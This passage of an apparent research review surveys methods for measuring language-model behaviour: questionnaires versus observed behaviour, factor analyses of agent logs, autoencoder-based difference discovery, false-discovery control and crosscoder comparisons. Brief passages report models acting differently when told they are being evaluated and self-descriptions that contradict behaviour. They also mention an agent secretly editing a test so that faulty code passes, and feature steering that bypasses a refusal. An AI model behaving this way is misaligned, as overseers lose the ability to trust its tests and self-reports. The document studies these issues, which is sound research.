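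*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) uses a questionnaire about chatbot behavior to try to separate these explanations. It covers 12 tendencies known from earlier research, such as flattering agreement, refusing harmless requests and hedging. For each tendency, Contreras wrote 20 statements, about half worded in the opposite direction, and five scenarios with four possible responses. One statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each of the 300 items 30 times, always in a new conversation.

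A factor analysis of the 240 statements, without the scenarios, produced five factors.

| Factor | Statements kept | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, gives structured answers, engages |
| Deference | 26 | Keeps to the request and withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refuses ambiguous requests, acts cautiously |
| Boldness | 10 | Gives original, confident and opinionated answers |
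| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help |

Contreras kept a statement only if it loaded at 0.40 or more on one factor and below 0.30 on the others, which left 100 of the 240. The five factors accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in the full set.

Contreras chose five factors by judgment. The preregistered plan was to use parallel analysis, but it suggested 19 factors. Contreras attributed most of these to minor effects of the method and instead compared solutions with five to nine factors. The five-factor solution kept the most statements, replicated best and was easy to interpret.

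The treatment of repeated runs may also have inflated the number of factors. The table had 375 rows, 15 runs for each of the 25 models, but runs of the same model are not independent respondents. With 240 unrelated statements, the largest eigenvalue in random data is typically about 3 for 375 independent rows and about 16 for 25. If the random tables in the parallel analysis also had 375 rows, far too many factors would have passed.

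### Split-half congruence

Contreras's main evidence for the five factors is that they replicated. The analysis used runs 1 to 15 and then runs 16 to 30, and Contreras compared the two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ:

φ = Σaⱼbⱼ / √(Σaⱼ² × Σbⱼ²)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the loadings of statement j on a factor in the first and second halves. If three statements load at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in the first half and at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in the second, φ is 0.99. If the loadings in the second half are instead 0.1, 0 and 0.8, φ is 0.20. By convention, two factors are considered equivalent if φ is 0.95 or more, and Contreras's five factors had values from 0.957 to 0.976.

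The high congruence shows that 15 runs are enough to measure these 25 models, but not that the same factors would appear in 25 others. Both halves contain the same models, which described themselves almost identically in each half, with factor scores that correlated at 0.965 or more. The correlations between statements therefore had to be similar too, including any that arose by chance in this set of models.

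As a stricter check, Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. In every analysis, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on their original factor, and in 13 of the 17, every factor had a φ of at least 0.90. But without OpenAI's four models, φ for verbosity fell to 0.61, so that factor depends heavily on how those four describe themselves.

The factors also reproduced the correlations between statements poorly. Contreras measured this on the second half of the runs with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that fits no better than one in which all the statements are unrelated. Researchers usually want at least 0.90. The CFI was 0.528 when each statement could depend on only one factor and 0.646 when it could depend on several. The CFI tends to fall as the number of statements grows, and a version with 30 statements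 reached 0.813. Even so, the five factors leave out much of what the statements have in common. Congruence can still be high because it compares each factor only with its counterpart in the other half and doesn't measure what both analyses missed.

### Consistent answers, different behaviour

To test whether the factors describe behaviour, Contreras assembled 20 ordinary user requests, four per factor, that left room for the relevant behaviour without asking for it. A request for restaurant recommendations, for example, gave a bold model the chance to be opinionated. Every model answered each request five times. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 answers on all five factors, and three language-model judges rated the full set.

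| Factor | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The 95 per cent interval for the mean correlation with human ratings runs from −0.07 to 0.18. Noisy ratings can't explain such a low correlation. People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, and the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. With only 25 models, a modest relationship on any one factor remains possible.

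Models' self-descriptions fail most clearly on guardedness, because it had the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 0.27 more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 more guarded.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation was 0.40, or 0.71 when corrected for unreliable measurement, but the interval around the uncorrected figure (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero. Self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words in the answers (0.12). It correlated somewhat better with unrequested offers of further help (0.35), so if the factor describes any behaviour, it is probably adding extras rather than giving longer answers.

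All five scales had excellent internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the statements in a scale receive similar answers, was at least 0.93 for each. But someone who always claims to be patient would also get a very consistent patience score, even if they were often impatient. Reliability shows that the answers measure something stable, which here may be only how a model describes itself. Contreras suggests that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, produces a coherent self-description without making behaviour match it.

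A factor found in agree-or-disagree answers may not carry over even to another kind of self-report. The 60 scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies as the statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (mean correlation −0.07).

Self-reports on responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and at 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who relied on the judges alone would have reached a different conclusion. The difference is only suggestive, because it was significant in a single test (p = 0.04) with no correction for other comparisons. It is still a reason to be careful with behavioural studies that use language models as raters.

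### Other evidence on self-reports

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, had already found a similar gap using questionnaires designed for humans. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tasks from psychology, including a card game measuring risk-taking. About 24 per cent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction that human research predicts, against 50 per cent expected by chance. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but hardly changed how often they gave in to a user who disagreed with them.

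Contreras's results make it less likely that the use of human traits alone explains this gap. Model size may matter, however. For the largest Qwen model, 82 per cent of the associations went in the expected direction, but it was the only one of the 12 models whose interval excluded chance.

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree. In *MindShift*, they gave 41 models scales from the MMPI, a questionnaire for personality and psychological disorders, and report that scores on its defensiveness scale correlated strongly with response length. Other scales correlated with safety and reasoning benchmarks. But self-reports can predict behaviour without describing it. The questionnaire answers clustered by model family, and models from one family may also share habits such as writing long responses. With 18 scales compared against several outcomes, a few strong correlations could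 also be due to chance.

Self-reports are more informative when they concern a specific answer. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models completed 38 tasks and rated each answer immediately afterwards on qualities such as effort, ability and pleasantness. Ratings of effort and ability predicted which answers were wrong, usually better than stated confidence did. This is compatible with Contreras's findings, because a model's ratings of its own answers can separate its likely mistakes from its successes even if its general self-description is uninformative about how it differs from other models.

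Researchers can also run factor analysis on answers from simulated people. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) had five models generate students' answers to a 44-item questionnaire about learning. Gemini 2 Flash's answers came closest to the factors expected from research on real students. This is evidence about how well Gemini imitates the way people answer, not about how Gemini itself behaves.

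### From agent logs to features

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 logs of AI agents' behaviour from 21 public benchmarks instead of asking models about themselves. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as reading a file, running a command and checking the result. It runs inside a harness, the software that carries out its commands and returns the output.

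Zhao and colleagues removed the many logs that were too short, lacked the individual steps or came from models outside the study's scope. They also removed any model with data on only one type of task. They then sampled at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness, so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models, covering 12 types of task and 50 harnesses. Their method, A-B-D (for "Agent Behavioral-Data"), turns these runs into factors in four stages.

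1. **Count features.** A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each of 947,383 steps using a fixed taxonomy of ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning and executing. The labels gave 211 features, which record how often each action occurs, which actions occur together, which follow which, and when in the run they occur. LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories, added 107 features from the agents' prose.
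2. **Remove the effects of task and harness.** A regression treats each value as the sum of an overall average, a task effect, a harness effect, a model effect and a remainder. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the estimated task and harness effects.
3. **Filter the features.** Three tests cut the 318 features to 79, of which 31 concern actions and 48 concern language.
4. **Find the factors.** They averaged each remaining feature over a model's runs and analysed the action and language features separately.

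The second-stage regression has to include the model effect. Otherwise, if one verbose model accounted for most runs in a particular harness, the regression would attribute the extra words to the harness, and subtracting the harness effect would remove a real difference between models. The equation only adds effects together, so it can't correct for a harness that changes one model's behaviour more than another's.

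| Filter | Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's runs on a task give similar averages (corrected reliability of at least 0.7) | 179 |
| Consistency | Models' values on one type of task correlate with their values on others (at least 0.3 on average) | 118 |
| Discrimination | Differences between models account for at least 10 per cent of the variance between runs | 79 |

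The last requirement allows up to 90 per cent of the variance to lie between runs of the same model. At that limit, a single run would provide little information about the model, but the mean of 30 independent runs would have a reliability of 0.77.

### Six behavioural factors

Parallel analysis kept two factors for the action features and four for the language features. Each percentage below is a share of the variance in one of these sets, not in both together.

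| Factor | Share of variance | Behaviour at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Planful (actions) | 43% | States the next move at almost every step |
| Deliberate (actions) | 35% | Analyses each result before acting |
| Talkative (language) | 28% | Writes full sentences with many pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs |
| Responsible (language) | 19% | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
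| Energetic (language) | 17% | Narrates its own checks with positive interjections |
| Absolutist (language) | 7% | Uses many negations and words such as "all" and "never" |

Zhao and colleagues named the factors after seeing the loadings, and some of the names are broader than the features justify. The "Talkative" factor reflects the form of sentences, not how much an agent writes. "Polite" would be a closer name for the "Responsible" factor, because none of its features measure whether an agent took care with a user's files.

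To test stability, they repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out one type of task each time. Both action factors reappeared every time, with a φ of at least 0.97. The language features were less stable, giving four factors in six of the repetitions and between three and six in the others. The average φ was 0.97 for the talkative and responsible factors, 0.93 for energetic and 0.91 for absolutist. Without software engineering tasks, φ for absolutist fell to 0.61.

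This is a better test than repeating a questionnaire, because a model could easily behave differently when the tasks change. But any two repetitions share most of their data, and all of them use the same pool of models.

The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries are apparently the same model, so they serve as an accidental retest. On five of the factors, they differ by 0.32 to 0.70 standard deviations, less than the 1.1 expected for two models picked at random. On the absolutist factor, one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66. The runs under the two names may have come from different benchmarks or harnesses, whose effects the adjustment didn't fully remove, but a gap of three standard deviations still makes it hard to regard this factor as a trait of the model.

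Zhao and colleagues also compared the six factors with the models' self-reported Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, about what unrelated scores would give with this many models. The energetic factor correlated at only 0.07 with extraversion, its closest match, and the responsible factor correlated at −0.20 with agreeableness, the opposite of the expected direction. These results show that the gap between self-report and behaviour found in specially designed tests also appears in ordinary agent work. But the self-reports came from a human questionnaire, so the comparison can't rule out the explanation that Contreras set out to test.

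### Structure that comes from the features

Some of the action factors' strength comes from counting the same behaviour in several ways. Suppose an agent plans in 60 per cent of its steps, regardless of what it did before. Planning then follows 60 per cent of its reasoning steps, and the same share of its execution, evaluation and reflection steps. These features rise and fall together because they all depend on how often the agent plans. Of the 31 action features, 20 involve planning or reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the two factors correspond to those behaviours. The 43 and 35 per cent partly reflect how many features measure each behaviour.

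The language features overlap too. LIWC-22 counts the word "I" as a first-person pronoun, a personal pronoun, a pronoun and a function word, so a single habit, such as using "I" often, can affect several features.

The labels for planning and reasoning are also the least certain part of the data. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's labels with a human annotator's on 56 steps. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the human found planning in 11 and reasoning in 8. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two annotators always agree, was 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.30 over all the categories. Random errors would largely average out over hundreds of thousands of steps. But if GPT-OSS-120B mistakes a certain style of writing for planning, models that write that way will get higher planful scores however many steps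 it labels.

Missing text could have a similar effect. Almost all of OpenAI's models score below average on the planful factor, and some of their planning may be missing from the logs because OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of its proprietary reasoning models. GPT-4.1 also scores low (−1.10) even though it has no hidden reasoning stage, so missing text can't be the whole explanation.

### What 80 models can support

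Chance correlations have a standard error of about 0.11 with 80 models, compared with 0.20 with Contreras's 25. A table of 80 rows and 48 unrelated columns typically has a largest eigenvalue of about 3, or 6 per cent of the total variance. The three largest language factors, at 17 to 28 per cent, are well above that level, but the absolutist factor, at 7 per cent, is only just above it. Parallel analysis kept the absolutist factor because its eigenvalue only had to exceed the fourth-largest random eigenvalue.

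The 80 models are not independent respondents. Those in the published scores come from 11 developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about two-fifths of them. The planful factor could partly separate OpenAI's models from the rest, much as Burnham's second benchmark component separated Claude from OpenAI's models. Zhao and colleagues tested stability by leaving out tasks, which can't show whether it does. Repeating the analysis with one developer left out at a time, as Contreras did, would show whether planfulness also distinguishes models within the remaining families.

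Release date accounts for a large part of some factors. The squared correlation between two measures is the share of variance they have in common.

| Factor | Correlation with release date | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.42 | 18% |
| Deliberate | −0.24 | 6% |
| Talkative | −0.36 | 13% |
| Responsible | −0.68 | 46% |
| Energetic | −0.53 | 28% |
| Absolutist | −0.06 | Under 1% |

Nearly half of the variation in the responsible factor is therefore associated with release date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, have by far the highest scores. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agentic work has replaced the conversational style of earlier models with terser language. If so, "we", "please" and "thanks" may form one factor partly because changes in training made them all rarer over the same period.

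Removing the effect of date from every feature before the factor analysis would help separate the two, as it did for benchmark scores. *CogBattery* (2026) reports a similar check for model size, using 54 models and a set of cognitive tasks. The first component explained 39 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. With the effect of size removed, its share fell to 27 per cent, but parallel analysis still kept two dimensions. The responsible factor might also shrink without disappearing.

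Release date could also explain why more planful agents succeed more often. Newer models are generally both more capable and more planful, so planful scores could correlate with task success even if stating a plan made no difference. The correlation was 0.38, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly aids performance. A better test would be to tell the same model to plan more or less often.

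### Expected and unexpected dimensions

The dimensions found in both studies were unanticipated only in that nobody specified how the features would combine. For instance, Contreras's responsiveness factor combined statements from 11 of the 12 original tendencies. The behavioural features come from real work, but they limit what a factor analysis can find just as a questionnaire's statements do. In a taxonomy of ten actions, an agent that secretly edited a test so that its faulty code would pass would probably be classed as "executing", the same as an agent that ran ordinary commands.

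Neither study tested its factors on new models or showed that they contradicted a recorded expectation. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, came closer to measuring surprise. They chose 24 traits in advance, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, and pushed three models toward each trait using instructions, examples or further training. They then measured how the other traits changed. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance.

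In this design, each row is an attempt to change a model, so researchers can add rows without waiting for developers to release new models. The factors describe which traits change together when someone modifies a model, but released models may not differ from one another in the same way. The evidence comes from only three models, two of which are versions of the same model, and a single language model judged all the answers. Some changes occurred no matter which trait was targeted, so the factors may partly reflect general side effects of the procedure.

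Hunter and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the changes from descriptions of the traits, without access to the results. For models trained on examples of a trait, its best forecasts correlated at about 0.35 with the actual changes. Predictions based on how the other models changed after the same training reached 0.71. Much of the pattern therefore repeated across models but was hard to predict from the trait descriptions. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

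## Searching AI outputs for differences nobody specified

A factor analysis of questionnaires or agent logs can only combine features that someone has already defined. Newer tools generate the features or descriptions themselves. Some use features learned by a sparse autoencoder, and others have a language model read samples of output and propose differences. Most compare known collections, such as answers from an old and a new version of a chatbot. The researcher still chooses what to compare, as with a classifier, but the tool describes how the collections differ.

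### From a text to a row of features

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of several thousand activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it typically responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list x into a longer list of features, a, and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ is usually a function that replaces negative values with zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give one common training objective:

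loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in a)

The second term penalizes active features, so each token has only a few. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with a handful of linear features would do much the same as PCA, describing every text with the same few directions. The sparse version can have far more features than there are activations, because each text needs only a few of them.

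Jiang and colleagues described a whole answer by taking each feature's highest activation on any token and recording whether the feature was present. This gives a document-feature matrix whose columns have labels such as "model is stuck in repetitive output loop" instead of single words. The features describe the text, not the internals of the model that wrote it, so one reader model can process answers from any source.

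An invented comparison of a target model with two others shows how the frequencies become a list of differences.

| Feature | Target | Model B | Model C | Target minus highest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the user meant | 35% | 12% | 15% | +20 points |
| Uses bullet points | 70% | 40% | 72% | −2 points |
| Apologises | 5% | 9% | 4% | −4 points |

Only the first feature distinguishes the target from every other model. Bullet points clearly separate the target from model B, but the rule drops them because model C uses them just as much. Because the rule keeps only features unique to one model, it misses habits that two or three models share.

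### Tests with planted differences

Jiang and colleagues checked the method on film descriptions with known genres and on answers one model wrote in different tones. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. These averages don't give the share of differences recovered, since 0.75 could mean that half the labels were right and the other half only related.

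They also looked for features that tend to occur together in the same text. For this they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of texts that contain each feature, and p(i, j) is the share that contains both. NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that only ever appear together. If 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and 50 contain emojis, including all 10 Croatian ones, the NPMI is log(20)/log(100) = 0.65. Many pairs with high values are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings.

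The planted versions were Croatian texts full of emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The experimenters mixed ten such texts into 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder's features recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found the pairs only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. This is good evidence that counting features is more dependable than asking a language model to list correlations when a pattern affects 1 per cent of a collection.

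Clustering brings back the problem of texts being grouped by topic. When Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using ordinary embeddings, the groups were solutions to problems about time and distance, about money, and about counting objects. When they clustered again using only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups differed in how the solutions were written. One group used "First" and "Then", another used connectives such as "so" and "since", and another gave bare calculations. Named features let an analyst remove topic without labelling any texts, but the analyst has to specify which aspect to keep.

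### What open searches found

For comparisons where the true differences were not known, Jiang and colleagues wrote new labels for the 200 features that differed most. A language model condensed these into at most ten proposed differences, and another model then checked every response for each proposed difference. They found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities and invites interaction more often than nine other models.

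It also found differences between closely related models. LLaVA-Next, an image-and-text model whose language component came from Vicuna-7B, inserted odd words such as "nobody" into its answers 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna did. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved programming problems with and without a prompt saying that it was being evaluated. With the prompt, structured thinking was 19 points more common, and formal definitions in an academic tone, which a researcher might not have thought to count, were 18 points more common.

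On average, the differences proposed from the autoencoder's features were larger than those proposed by two methods that used only language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much. The autoencoder's differences tended to be specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language models proposed broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. But a measure based on frequency favours common habits, and rare dangerous answers hardly affect it, just as they hardly affect a classifier's accuracy.

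Jiang and colleagues next compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 chat prompts and looked for features that became more frequent with each generation. Later models gave more nuanced answers that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onward they offered personalised follow-ups. The search for features that occur together also suggested that newer models more often give objects human qualities during role-play. The researchers tested this on 185 newly generated role-play prompts. The behaviour became more common across the generations, and GPT-5 showed it almost every time. This result is stronger than the Grok-4 one because the researchers confirmed it on new prompts rather than on those that had suggested it.

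The most thorough case concerns Tulu-3, a chatbot trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In 10,000 of its training examples, features for mathematics, lists and the typesetting language LaTeX in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers. Many mathematics answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data. The researchers then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. It had learned the phrase and used it most when a problem had several parts and featured a character. It also used the phrase on some programming problems, while Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never used it.

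The phrase is harmless, but the same steps would apply to a harmful habit. A search without labels found an odd association in the training data that predicted a behaviour, and new prompts confirmed the prediction. The language-model baseline had missed the association.

### Why long lists contain false differences

A search over tens of thousands of features will find some large gaps by chance. Suppose two identical models each give 1,000 answers, and each of 61,521 features appears in about half of them. The gap on any one feature has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the features are independent, the largest gap will typically be nearly 10 points. Grok-4's gaps of 46 and 20 points are far too large to explain by chance, but a gap of 5 points on a common feature would be little evidence of a real difference.

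Trends carry the same risk. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so if the order were random for each feature, about 500 of the 61,521 features would rise at every step from the oldest model to the newest. The size of a rise is therefore better evidence than whether it occurs at every step.

Significance tests alone don't solve the problem. In another invented case, a researcher tests 1,000 candidate differences, of which 20 are real. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the test passes 80 per cent of the real differences and 5 per cent of the others.

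| | Candidates | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences | 20 | 16 |
| No difference | 980 | 49 |

Of the 65 candidates that pass, 49 (75 per cent) are false. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen limit q by requiring stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most (k/m) × q, and keeps every candidate up to that rank. For ten candidates and q = 0.05, the five smallest p-values might be as follows.

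| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

If the other five p-values are above 0.05, the procedure keeps three candidates, whereas the usual threshold would keep five. The correction works only if the p-values are valid, and a p-value isn't valid if it's computed from the same answers that suggested the difference.

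### Proposing differences and testing them on new answers

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) separate the two steps in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their method compares a model with a modified version of itself and does not need a sparse autoencoder.

1. Sort the prompts into groups with related content, and collect both models' answers to the same prompts.
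2. Hold back some of the prompts in each group for testing.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 answers from each model, taken from the remaining prompts, and ask it to describe the difference in at most 100 words.
4. Give the description to a different language model along with one held-back prompt and answer. Without knowing the source, this model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches one model rather than the other.
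5. Test whether the scores separate the two models better than chance, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across all the descriptions with q = 0.05.

A description's strength is its AUC, here the probability that an answer from one model scores higher on it than an answer from the other. With 135 descriptions and a significance threshold of 0.05/135, the smallest AUC that can pass is about 0.72 for 80 held-back answers and 0.60 for 400.

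To test the method, Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas, one at a time, by adding an instruction to a Gemini model's prompt. They looked for each persona using 35 groups of prompts about other traits and repeated the search four times. An average of 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. A separate language model rated 65 per cent of the descriptions as matching the planted persona, and every run had at least one match.

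The hit rate is encouraging, although counting one match in 35 as a success is lenient, and an instruction to adopt a persona probably changes behaviour more than most accidental side effects do. The remaining third of the descriptions usually captured a related but vaguer trait, yet nearly all of them passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.90. A description can therefore help tell two models apart without correctly identifying what changed.

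The real modifications were of three kinds. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's worked reasoning. Knowledge editing changed ten facts in another Llama model by editing its weights directly. Unlearning was meant to remove a third model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The prompts came from collections of persona statements, openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

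| Modification | Persona statements (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model often drifted into writing about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, so this side effect is plausible. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test that measured only "Yes" or "No" answers to the persona statements had shown almost no change. After unlearning, the model more often left sentences incomplete or filled them with vague or wrong details, but the effect was weak (the highest AUC was 0.644).

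The zero in the table is the main evidence about false alarms. GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions of how the unlearned model differed on persona statements, and none passed in any of the three runs. The test evidently rejects plausible descriptions that the answers don't support. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would measure the false-alarm rate more directly, because the unlearned model did differ from the original on other prompts.

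A description can pass the test even if parts of it are false. One description in the distillation case attributed narrative asides, sweeping claims, contradictions and occasional endorsement of problematic statements to the original model, and step-by-step analysis, ethical caution and transparency to the distilled one. If only the step-by-step analysis were real, a reader could still use the description to identify the models. Pope and colleagues had GPT-5 summarise the descriptions as separate themes, which are easier to read, but they did not run the test on the themes.

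### Controlling the false discovery rate

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-driven searches report patterns that aren't there. It tested five strategies, including asking the target model about itself and giving an investigating agent a research log. None used a statistical test, and the agent itself judged whether it had discovered a behaviour. The estimated false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to 0.95.

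The researchers had no list of a model's true behaviours to score against, so they tried to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries. Their main estimate of the number of false discoveries relies on p-values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for false discoveries but are mostly small for real ones. If 10 of 40 discoveries have p-values above 0.5, about 20 of the 40 are probably false.

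An agent that chooses its next query after seeing earlier results violates the assumptions of ordinary corrections. Madras and colleagues therefore used e-values, which measure evidence against the claim that there is no effect. An e-value averages at most 1 when that claim is true, and it is possible to multiply e-values from successive rounds. One way to obtain them from a p-value is

E = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

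For κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and three such rounds give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The product is like the money held by someone who starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly against the hypothesis of no effect.

The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the k strongest hypotheses if the weakest of them has an e-value of at least K/(kα), where K is the number of hypotheses allowed for and α is the target false discovery rate. If K = 100 and α = 0.1, ten hypotheses pass together only if each has an e-value of at least 100. Adding this step to the existing strategies, with half of the queries reserved for testing, reduced the false discovery rate to about 0.1 but lost 36 per cent of the true discoveries.

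Part of the loss comes from having to set K in advance. If the search tests only 40 hypotheses, the threshold in the example could have been 40 instead of 100. The researchers' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence passes a set level or after a fixed number of rounds. In DISCO's standard form, the agent choosing what to test next sees only rough categories of evidence, so detailed results can't influence how many hypotheses it tries. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

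In each of the five tasks, the researchers named a behaviour in advance and searched for the conditions under which it occurs. For example, they asked when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and when it draws cats of a particular colour disproportionately often. The search could find unexpected conditions, but these tasks did not test whether it could find unexpected behaviours. The researchers also caution that a confirmed pattern may depend on how the prompts were generated.

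### Comparing the words that models predict

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compared models by recording the probability that each of two models gave to every word in existing text, so the models didn't have to write anything. They represented each word as a list of 770 numbers, with 768 describing the word in its context and two giving the probabilities. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these lists.

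Two numbers would have little influence among 770, so the researchers scaled them up until they made up 70 per cent of the total magnitude. For each feature, they examined the words that activated it most, up to 50, and kept the feature only if one model predicted those words clearly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad labels.

The comparisons covered versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words. Larger models were better at predicting unusual styles, such as archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted text worse overall than the version without chat training, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them, many of which involved narrative, web content and common phrases. Comparisons between Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most features, although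 the models' average scores were nearly identical. Many of these features concerned tabs, commas and quotation marks.

A model that predicts a word well in other people's text may not use it often in its own. Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight predictions about specific strings on 500 texts written freely by each of two models. Six were confirmed at the 5 per cent significance level and would also pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Another prediction concerned "morrow", which didn't appear in the sample, but in a larger set of 5,000 texts Llama used it 20 times and OLMo never did, as predicted.

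The differences are real but mostly minor. The researchers acknowledge that they relied largely on their own interpretation of the features, and that the results depend on the embeddings, the autoencoder's settings and the quality of the automatic labels.

### Comparing internal features

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared two models' internal activations using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models' activations on the same text. Because a crosscoder must reconstruct both models' activations, it tends to favour features that they share. The researchers therefore divided the features into those available only to model A, those available only to model B, and those available to both. The crosscoder must reconstruct each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones.

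In a simulation with 2,048 planted concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of those 102 than the standard crosscoder but generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work because later checks can remove false alarms but can't restore missed features.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Features exclusive to one model in a pair included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and DeepSeek, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing requests on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS. To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model generated text. Weakening the party feature made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally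 refused. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

A further check used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature into the other model's activations. If the translated feature had no similar effect there, the feature counted as exclusive. The main features all got the highest score on this check. This shows that the second model has no equivalent linear direction, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since Llama can presumably describe the Party's positions well.

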